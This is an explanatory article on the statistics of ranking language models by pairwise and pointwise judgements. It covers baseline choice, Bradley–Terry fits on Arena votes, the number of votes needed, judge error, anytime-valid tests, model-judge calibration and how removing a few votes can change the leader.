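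Even without cycles, the choice of baseline affected the order. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o 68%. Across 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline, only 20% of models had the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of models had the same place in a pair of rankings.

These percentages make the rankings seem less stable than they were, because two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved. Some of the swaps were probably due to chance, because a one-point difference in win rate is within the random error for 805 instructions.

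The alternative is a round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair of models. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results and compared the resulting order with Arena's human ranking. One of their measures was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so their values of tau can be converted into the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently.

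| Method | Adjusted for length? | Kendall's tau with Arena | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as baseline | No | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round-robin | No | 0.684 | 30 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as baseline | Yes | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round-robin | Yes | 0.863 | 13 |

The round-robin corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length corrected 17 or 18. With 20 models and one set of human ratings, a gain of four pairs could easily be luck. The judge's bias towards long answers mattered much more here than its circular preferences.

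Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). A new model first meets a random opponent on all the instructions. After each matchup, the program refits the strengths and picks the remaining opponent with the closest rating. The number of opponents grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, so the twentieth model meets five opponents instead of 19. SWIM's rankings and the full round-robin's agreed with Arena's almost equally well. Choosing opponents by their ratings could distort the fitted strengths, as in the five-player example, but it evidently did little harm with these models.

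### Why a middling baseline works best

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, asked which model makes the best baseline. Each of five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers could then rank the models using each one in turn as the baseline, and compare each ranking with the full round-robin ranking and Arena's human ranking. The table shows results for one judge, DeepSeek-V3.

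| Baseline | Kendall's tau with the round-robin | Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (mid-table) | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 (strongest) | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines, and the pattern held for the other judges and on AlpacaEval. Yet organisers often choose a strong model as the baseline. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, ranked second of the 20 models in Xu and colleagues' round-robin, so some of the improvement from their round-robin may have come from dropping a poor baseline.

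A very strong baseline wastes comparisons because it beats nearly every model. If two models both lose to it on a prompt, the organiser learns little about which of them is better. Assuming the two models' results are independent, they differ on 50% of prompts when each model beats the baseline half the time, but on only 18% when each beats it 10% of the time. A very weak baseline causes the same problem because both models usually win.

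In the experiment, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The judges could call a win slight or clear, so two models that both lost to o3 could still receive different verdicts. However, with o3 as the baseline, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

Most of the harm from using a baseline therefore seems to be random error. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues added prompts, the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose, and at about 600 prompts it nearly matched the round-robin's. More prompts wouldn't have closed the gap if circular preferences had been the main problem. The ranking based on o3, however, remained far behind.

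The researchers say the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with people differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges in a round-robin, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Even DeepSeek-V3's full round-robin had a tau of only 0.495 with people, so it put about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order.

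Whether a baseline is middling depends on the models being ranked, so for a group of leading models it should be about as strong as they are. Organisers can test possible baselines on a few prompts, since ten were enough to identify the least informative ones. With only three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model on Arena votes

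Tang and colleagues tested whether one strength per model could explain 1.49 million Arena votes. They randomly split the votes in half. They used the first half to estimate two extra numbers for each model, u and v, which can represent circular preferences through the quantity uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the second half, with and without terms built from these numbers. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the extra terms would improve the fit only by chance.

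A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, rejected the Bradley–Terry model with a p-value of about 0.001. An earlier version, which used each model's rating from the first half as the extra information, had not rejected it for Arena. Trying a second test weakens this evidence slightly. A third version, which accounted for Arena's use of past votes to choose opponents, rejected the model far more decisively, but it used running Elo ratings, so it may also have detected changes over time.

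With more than a million votes, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter. The p-value measures how sure we can be that a misfit exists, but the size of the misfit has to be measured separately.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model directly. For pairs of language models with at least three opponents in common, they compared the log-odds in head-to-head votes with the log-odds implied by the results against those opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the two should rise together with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model, where the implied odds are known to be too close to even.

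They also tested a statistical model that allows circular preferences. It lowered the average loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002 and predicted unseen pairs less well than plain Bradley–Terry. Their correction for related models improved predictions, but it changed no model's rating by more than 8 points or its rank by more than three places.

Near the top of a leaderboard, the random error in the ratings is usually as large as this correction. Cycles among lower-ranked models also needn't affect first place. In an early set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the selected models had no consistent overall order, but GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time.

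### Different rankings for different users

An overall ranking can be accurate and still suit some users badly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports that 72% of the decisive votes in a 2025 set of about 89,000 votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This doesn't by itself show that groups of users disagree, because 72% of votes would also cancel if everyone had the same tastes and the better model won 64% of the time.

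The stronger evidence comes from separate rankings by language. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last of 52 models in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But the researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models, so some of the most extreme differences are probably due to chance.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a list of top models serves a varied public. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model outside it, the share of users who prefer that model to all k is no more than a limit proportional to 1/k. A top ten of models that please the majority could fail, because a sizeable minority might prefer the model in fifteenth place to all ten. The paper uses LMArena's data to show that a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail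 this test.

### What an average score leaves out

Pointwise scores always give a consistent order, because an order based on numbers can't be circular. They also don't depend on which opponents a model faces. But an average score can hide the same disagreement across prompts. Here are made-up scores for the three specialised models from earlier.

| Prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9 | 8 | 7 |
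| Writing | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A is the better choice for a programmer and B for a novelist, even though the models' averages are equal. If A's coding score rises to 10, its average rises to 8.3 and it takes first place, although C still scores higher than A on two of the three kinds of prompt. Scores can produce a ranking in such a case because they include the size of each lead, but this helps only if a one-point lead means the same thing in coding as in writing.

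Converting the scores into pairwise verdicts recreates the cycle. A outscores B on coding and mathematics, B outscores C on coding and writing, and C outscores A on writing and mathematics. On any single prompt, the verdicts are consistent as long as each answer keeps the same score and only equal scores count as ties. A judge that contradicts itself in pairwise comparisons may be just as unreliable when it scores answers, but its mistakes then appear as random error in the scores and don't produce a cycle that would reveal them.

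## How many comparisons are needed, and what judge noise adds

Suppose judges prefer model A's answer to model B's with probability ½ + δ, and an organiser collects n decisive votes (votes that name a winner). Each vote is close to a coin flip, so A's share of the votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference if A's share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For a 90% chance of finding it, known as 90% power, A's expected share has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond that limit:

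δ = (1.96 + 1.282)/(2√n), so n ≈ 2.63/δ²

| Gap in Elo points | Preference margin δ | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.140 | 134 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 515 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 3,180 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 50,800 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. An organiser who stops when the margin of error equals the expected gap, δ, needs only 0.96/δ² votes but has just a 50% chance of detecting the gap.

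If 35% of votes are ties, getting 515 decisive votes takes about 790 votes in all. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't lower that total, because it makes the results less variable but also brings A's share closer to one half, and the two effects cancel.

The table assumes that the organiser tests only one pair of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and testing them all while keeping the chance of any false finding at 5% requires a stricter test and about 2.3 times as many votes per pair.

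A leaderboard compares two models mostly through their votes against other opponents. If a model has m votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, its rating has a margin of error of about 681/√m points. Arena's leading model in November 2026 had 4,262 votes, which gives a margin of 10 points, the same as Arena published. The gap between two such ratings includes the errors of both, so each model needs twice as many votes as a direct comparison would take. The top two models were seven points apart. Establishing which is better would take about 26,000 decisive votes between them, or about 52,000 for each against other opponents.

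Arena uses a stricter standard, treating two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Getting the same 90% chance of completely separating two models' intervals takes at least 1.6 times as many votes as testing the gap between them.

### The same calculation for scores

With pointwise rating, the number of prompts depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2, one model's true average is 0.1 points higher, and each model answers its own set of n prompts. The gap between the two averages then has a variance of 2 × 2²/n, and the same test with the same power needs

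n = (1.96 + 1.282)² × 2 × 2²/0.1² ≈ 8,400 prompts per model

If both models answer the same prompts and their scores on a prompt correlate at 0.5, half of that variance cancels and 4,200 prompts are enough. In the experiment where GPT-5 scored answers to Arena prompts, 74% of the variation in scores was between prompts. A correlation of 0.74 would reduce the number of prompts needed to about 2,200.

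If the two models' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 points means that the better model scores higher on 52% of prompts, which corresponds to 14 Elo points. Recording only the winner on each prompt would raise the number of prompts needed from 4,200 to about 6,600, because it discards the size of each lead.

### Random judge error

Suppose a judge reverses a share ε of its verdicts at random. A loses some comparisons it should have won and wins some it should have lost, so its share becomes

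(½ + δ)(1 − ε) + (½ − δ)ε = ½ + δ(1 − 2ε)

The margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the number of votes grows by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Verdicts reversed | A true 100-point gap looks like | Increase in votes | Votes needed for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 points | – | 134 |
| 5% | 90 points | 1.2 times | 165 |
| 10% | 79 points | 1.6 times | 210 |
| 20% | 59 points | 2.8 times | 370 |
| 30% | 39 points | 6.3 times | 840 |
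| 40% | 20 points | 25 times | 3,350 |

Judge errors shrink large Elo gaps proportionally more than small ones. At an error rate of 20%, a 400-point gap appears as 187 points, and no gap can appear larger than 241, because even a perfect model would lose a fifth of its comparisons. The order of the models stays the same as long as the judge errs equally often for every pair.

LMSYS collected figures that allow a rough estimate of ε for Arena's visitors. Two graduate students independently judged a sample of comparisons that visitors had already voted on, spending three to five minutes on each to check facts with a search engine. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

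| Comparison | Visitors and expert 1 | Visitors and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

If two judges make mistakes independently, at rates ε₁ and ε₂, their rate of agreement a satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). Three judges form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for each judge's error rate. By this calculation, visitors picked the worse answer about 22% of the time in the first comparison and 13% in the second. But the calculation assumes that every prompt has one better answer, and LMSYS found that most of the experts' disagreement came from prompts where a judge could reasonably prefer either answer.

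Arena's published gaps already reflect its visitors' mistakes, so they need no correction when used with the first table. The correction applies when an organiser plans to test a gap with a less reliable judge than the one used to measure it.

Asking the judge several times about each prompt is usually a poor use of the budget. If ε is 20%, an organiser who asks once per prompt needs 2.8 times as many prompts and calls as with a perfect judge. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the error rate to 10.4% if the mistakes are independent. The organiser then needs only 1.6 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge, but 4.8 times as many calls. Repetition makes sense when prompts are scarce, for example because experts have to write them.

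Random error in pointwise scores makes them more variable but doesn't shrink the average gap between models. In the example with 4,200 shared prompts, the difference between two scores has a variance of 4. If the judge adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, the variance rises to 6 and the organiser needs 6,300 prompts. A constant offset doesn't affect the gap if the same judge scores every model, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. But if a harsh judge scores one model and a lenient judge scores another, the difference in harshness changes the measured gap.

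### Why more votes don't remove a bias

Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge likes A's style, which raises A's share of the votes to 52%. With 1,000 votes, the test wrongly finds A better about 24% of the time. With 10,000 votes, it does so about 98% of the time, because the extra votes reduce the random error but not the judge's bias. If B were 10 Elo points better, the same bias would still put A ahead, and more votes would make the organiser more confident of the wrong order.

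*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which models judge answers to difficult prompts. A Gemini 2.5 model had a win rate of 79.0% on the leaderboard with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The margins of error, 2 and 2.5 percentage points, correctly described the random error in each result but did not account for the 30-point difference between judges.

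Votes can also share a small part of their error, a case between independent mistakes and a fixed bias. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates the effect for a margin of 0.05, which takes 1,051 independent votes to detect. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.0001, the number rises to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the shared error never averages out and leaves a standard error of about 11 Elo points however many people vote.

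Lee checked whether Arena votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect. This result was nearly inevitable because more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. The check also can't detect correlation between votes by the same person, or a taste that most voters share.

### How often two models are nearly tied

Lee also asked how many of the comparisons people make are large enough to show which model is better. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench, and called a pair nearly tied if its margin was 0.10 or less.

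| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin of all pairs | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Nearly tied pairs | 6 of 34 (18%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Median margin of nearly tied pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most pairs were easy to separate. According to the paper's introduction, nearly tied Arena pairs need 500 or more judgements. That figure is based on the six pairs' median margin of 0.072. For a margin of 0.10, the formula gives only 263.

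These shares are very uncertain because they come from only six and three nearly tied pairs, and they are weak evidence about today's best models. The first and thirtieth models on Arena's November leaderboard were 45 points apart, a margin of 0.064. Every pair among the top thirty therefore counts as nearly tied by Lee's definition, and separating even the first and thirtieth would take about 630 decisive votes between them. Narrower leaderboards have fewer votes and more uncertain rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, and the top five had an average of 27 possible ranks.

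Lee found nearly tied pairs in other fields too, including 41% of 66 pairs on BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them. That figure is probably too high, because some of the pairs had as few as ten decisive votes. If one model has a true win probability of 70% against another, ten votes will still split 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6 about a third of the time.

A practical approach is to run a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes, estimate the margin and use the formula to calculate how many votes the full study needs. If A wins 56% of 50 votes, the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 votes. But a share based on 50 votes has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true margin could be 0.20, which needs 66 votes, or zero, in which case there is no difference to detect. A pilot can show that a gap is large, but for a small gap it's safer to decide what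 difference would matter and plan for enough votes to detect it. A developer who would switch models for a 20-point Elo gain needs about 3,180 decisive votes, whatever the pilot finds.

Lee points out that finding no difference between two models after 500 votes doesn't show that they are equal, because a study of that size would usually miss a 20-point gap.

#### Choosing the prompts

Lee proves that concentrating on prompts that separate the models well can't save many votes in the worst case if the differences between models are spread thinly over many kinds of prompt. Sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs is then as good as any other plan, up to a constant factor.

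If most of the difference between two models is in a few kinds of prompt, a two-stage plan can improve the chance of finding it. The organiser first collects a few votes on every kind, then uses the remaining votes on the most promising ones. Lee tested this by resampling existing votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped by language, the plan didn't improve the average chance of finding a difference and sometimes reduced it, because random error in the first stage outweighed any gain from concentrating the votes. On MT-Bench, the average chance rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, and the largest gain for any pair was 17.5 percentage points.

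The two-stage plan also shows only whether the models differ on the chosen prompts, not which one wins more often on the original mix. For example, if A is better at coding and B at writing, a test concentrated on coding prompts will show a difference even when each model wins half of the comparisons on the original mix.

The paper recommends curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench for small budgets because, it argues, they produce larger margins than Arena. The evidence for this is weak. MT-Bench has the smaller margins in the table above. Lee also reports that results vary 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena, but nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote, so the calculation counts all of the voters' random error as variation between prompts.

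### Counting judge calls

Suppose an organiser wants to rank 20 models on 500 prompts with a language model as the judge.

| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Extra calls for a 21st model, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | 10,000 | – | 500 |
| Comparison with a baseline model | 9,500 | 19,000 | 500 |
| All pairs | 95,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

The baseline here is one of the 20 models. Comparing against an outside baseline would take 10,000 calls. A pairwise call also costs more than a pointwise one because the judge reads two answers.

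With a language model as judge, even the largest number of comparisons in the table is affordable. The paper on *JudgeArena*, an open-source program for running such evaluations, lists prices of $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 pairwise judgements for its main judges (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), so comparing all pairs in both orders would cost about $50 to $790. The cheapest judge, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, also tied for the best agreement with people. Human experts working at the pace of LMSYS's graduate students would need 4,750 to 7,900 hours for the 95,000 comparisons in one order.

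Comparing every pair of models is seldom necessary, because a Bradley–Terry fit can estimate the relative strength of two models from their results against others. If the 20 models are close in strength, the precision of a model's rating depends mainly on how many comparisons it takes part in. With 10,000 comparisons between randomly chosen models, each model takes part in about 1,000, and the margin of error is about 22 points. The full 95,000 would reduce it to 7 points if the results were independent, but the real gain is smaller because every pair is compared on the same 500 prompts.

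Random pairing also makes better use of a fixed number of comparisons than pairing every model with a baseline. With 20 models and 9,500 comparisons, each model other than the baseline takes part in only 500 if the baseline is in every comparison, but in 950 on average if pairs are random. If the results are independent, random pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap between two models other than the baseline. *Arena-Lite* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for tournaments. In its simulations, direct comparisons between models ranked them more accurately than comparisons with a baseline, across different numbers of models and prompts and different levels of judge accuracy.

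### Choosing which pairs to compare

A website that shows one pair at a time can use the votes so far to pick the next pair. In 2024, LMSYS described a rule that favours the pairs where another vote would narrow the confidence interval most:

chance of choosing a pair ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and s is the estimated standard deviation used for its confidence interval. If two pairs have the same s, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

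LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes.

| Target | Votes with the rule | Votes with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates for every pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 | 6,800 |
| Bradley–Terry strengths, to a precision of 0.3 (52 Elo points) | 16,400 | 17,200 |

The rule saved about 35% of the votes for win rates but only 5% for ratings. The win rate for a pair of models uses only votes on that pair, so it helps to collect more votes on pairs that have few. A rating uses all of a model's votes, and a model with few votes against one opponent usually has plenty against others.

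Newer methods, such as *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose pairs by how precisely their results would determine the models' strengths. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that choosing test questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than choosing them based on earlier results.

Arena gives more weight to votes on rarely sampled pairs, which keeps uneven sampling from distorting the ratings. Every pair still needs some minimum chance of selection, because if that chance is too low, the few votes on the pair get very large weights and make the ratings unstable.

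### Looking at the results before the end

The sample-size formula assumes that the organiser fixes the number of votes in advance and tests once. On a live leaderboard, people check the results every day, and the organiser may stop collecting votes when one model seems clearly ahead. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each check, so the chance that it misses at least once over many checks is much higher. An organiser who stops at the first clear result is likely to stop on one of these misses.

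In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and calculated the range of possible ranks for each model at 200 evenly spaced points. The usual methods wrongly declared one model better than another at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test. With a single check planned in advance, the same methods were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

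Anytime-valid intervals remain valid however often people check the results. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and stakes 10% of the current capital on A before each vote. A win for A multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The organiser can therefore check the capital after every vote and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20.

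With 60 wins and 40 losses, the capital is only 4.5. With 120 wins and 80 losses, it is 20.2, so the organiser can stop. In a one-sided test planned for exactly 100 votes, 60 wins would have been significant. In this example, being free to check the results at any time takes about twice as many votes.

Khosravi and Huo give each pair of models several such gamblers with different stakes and combine their capital to test whole orderings of the models. In the simulation with 200 looks, this method was wrong in 1.6% of runs. It can also save work, because the organiser can stop testing a model once its position is clear. Using real results for 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to establish whether each model belonged in the top three. Most of the models were far from third place. When they included only the twenty best models, they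 needed 31%.

The method works with scores between 0 and 1 on shared questions, so it suits pointwise rating but not votes between two models. For votes, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* uses a similar approach and chooses each new pair of models based on earlier results.

### Ratings from model judges

A developer with a new model may want to use language models as judges instead of waiting for thousands of people to vote. Kargi and Salinas tested how closely such judges could reproduce human ratings. They took 55 models from a public set of Arena votes and had each of eight open-weight judges evaluate about 25,000 of the same comparisons. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The researchers then averaged the score differences over the criteria and both orders of the answers.

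When they turned each difference into a win, loss or tie and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, the judges' ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 45.9 Elo points. Each model took part in about 900 comparisons, so random error would average only about 9 points. Most of the error was therefore systematic, with strong models rated too high and weak models too low.

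A judge that averages twelve score differences can widen Elo gaps, whereas flipped verdicts narrow them. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, which pulls win rates towards one half. The judge is more consistent, so if it scores one model slightly higher on nearly every prompt, it gives that model nearly every win. The Elo gap is then much wider than the one computed from people's verdicts.

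The remedy is to keep the size of the difference. Kargi and Salinas convert a difference of s points into a win probability with a logistic curve:

win probability = 1/(1 + e^(−βs))

β comes from fitting the curve to human votes on other models, so the method needs no votes on the new one. For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60. An answer that scores 9 to the other's 8 then counts as 65% of a win, and one that scores 8 to the other's 2 counts as 97%. With ordinary verdicts, both would count as full wins.

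| Judge | Average error, wins and losses | Average error, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 points | 17.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Average of all eight judges | 45.9 points | 17.9 points |

The order of the models hardly changed, so the improvement is in the estimated distances between them. This helps a developer predict how often people will prefer the new model, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two similar models is better.

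The researchers use conformal prediction to show how far a rating could be off, basing the width of an interval on the method's past errors. For each model with both human and judge-based ratings, they divide the difference between the two by the judge-based rating's random error. They then find a multiple large enough to cover about 90% of the results. The new model's interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus that multiple of its own random error. This interval accounts for the judge's typical bias, which an ordinary interval leaves out.

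The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide with win probabilities, depending on the judge, and 132 to 261 points wide with wins and losses. Even the narrowest of these is wider than the 45 points that separated the top thirty models on Arena in November. The guarantee also holds only on average, for new models that resemble the earlier ones. A judge that favours models from its own family can still give one of them a rating outside its interval.

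Errors are larger with fewer comparisons. Lushtaku and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons covering 20 models, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, and got an average error of 54 points. Using probabilities instead of plain verdicts again reduced the error considerably. Random error explains part of the 54 points, since each model took part in at most a few hundred comparisons. The models were also recent and close in strength, which makes individual verdicts hard to predict. In a related test on English prompts, the judges agreed with Arena's voters at a kappa of at most 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 prompts themselves, their kappa was only 0.2.

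An organiser who can collect some human votes can use them to correct the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* does this while allowing the site to choose pairs as it goes. For a single win rate, the idea is

estimate = average judge prediction on many prompts without votes + average of (human vote − judge prediction) on the prompts with votes

If the judge overrates A by 5 percentage points, the first term is 5 points too high and the second is 5 points too low, so the bias cancels. The method also gives less weight to the judge's predictions for pairs where those predictions are uninformative.

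The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's predictions and individual human votes. If prompts without votes are plentiful, the number of human votes needed falls by a fraction r². For two evenly matched models, a judge that agrees with 75% of the votes has a correlation of 0.5 and saves 25% of them, while one that agrees with 60% has a correlation of 0.2 and saves 4%. In simulations, the researchers reduced the total cost of an evaluation by up to 53%, partly by showing expensive models less often. They also proved that, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly, a site must keep collecting human votes on a pair of models to estimate the pair's win rate with the usual precision.

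## How easily a finished leaderboard changes

Confidence intervals reflect only the random error in the votes, so a leaderboard can be stable by that measure and still depend on a handful of votes. A stricter check is to find the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking.

Suppose two models have split 10,000 votes evenly and an organiser removes 100 of them. If the organiser picks the votes at random, wins and losses mostly cancel, and the gap between the models typically moves by about 0.35 Elo points. If all 100 are wins for the same model, the gap moves by 3.5 points. In general, removing k votes that favour the same model moves the gap about √k times as far as removing k random ones.

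### Finding the votes that matter most

Trying every possible removal isn't practical, because a set of 57,477 votes contains 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence scores instead. These estimate how far removing each vote would move the fitted strengths, without repeating the fit. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to votes that someone reverses or adds. For a removed vote,

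change in strengths ≈ −(y − p) × H⁻¹x

Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is its fitted win probability. The difference y − p measures how surprising the result was. The vector x has +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. H is the curvature of the log-likelihood, so H⁻¹x is larger when the two models have few other votes.

In the earlier example with 420 comparisons, model A led B by 67 points, and both had also played C. The formula gives these effects:

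| Vote removed | Size of the surprise | Change in A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| One of A's 60 wins over B | 0.40 | −2.6 points |
| One of B's 40 wins over A | 0.60 | +3.8 points |
| One of A's 5 losses to C | 0.77 | +4.6 points |
| One of B's 90 losses to C | 0.70 | −0.2 points |

A's losses to C matter most because they were unexpected and A played C only 20 times. B's losses to C were almost as unexpected, but B played C 300 times, so one result hardly changes B's rating.

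A program looks for a reversal by sorting the votes by their effect on the gap, removing the most influential ones and fitting the strengths again. In the example, removing 22 of A's wins over B, or 5% of all the votes, puts B ahead. The second fit confirms that any reversal the program finds is real. But the program can miss some reversals, because a group of votes may have a large joint effect even if none looks influential alone. Huang and colleagues ran the check on about 50,000 votes in less than three minutes on a laptop.

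### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, one on a question about packaging Python code and the other on C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it predicted that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4-0125-preview's answer in both cases. That doesn't justify deleting the votes, since an organiser who discards surprising results will bias the ranking towards its existing order.

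Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove five votes from the same set, or reverse three, to change the leader. Reversing a vote has a larger effect than removing it because one model loses a win and the other gains one. The gap between the leading models probably differed slightly between the two studies, but in both, changing fewer than one vote in 10,000 was enough to change the leader.

| Comparisons | Total | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
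|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Huang and colleagues confirmed that 18 removals were enough on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by models. The search that found a set of 179 removals therefore probably missed a smaller one.

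Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 changes to the Arena votes and compared the new ranking with the original. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered Kendall's tau from 1 to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Random changes had much less effect, and tau stayed close to 1.

### Why first place was so fragile

Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, 100 times. The leader stayed the same in 77% of the trials, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1%. Removing a random 1% of votes moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that stays first in 77% of trials is ahead by only about 7% of a standard error. The trials with 0.1% imply about 6%. Based on these votes alone, there was therefore about a 53% chance that the first-placed model was really better than the second. This small lead explains why two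 of the 57,477 votes could change the order.

The leader was more secure against weaker rivals. After the researchers excluded every comparison involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more to change the leader. That number rose to 63 when they also excluded the third- to fifth-placed models.

Removing a small share of the votes can erase even a statistically significant lead. If two models have n decisive votes between them, a leader whose lead is just significant at the 5% level has 1.96√n more wins than losses, so removing that many of the leader's wins erases the lead.

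| Votes between the two models | Removals that erase a just-significant lead | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

Large leaderboards can look fragile in this test partly because they can detect smaller gaps, so a low percentage doesn't by itself mean the votes are poor.

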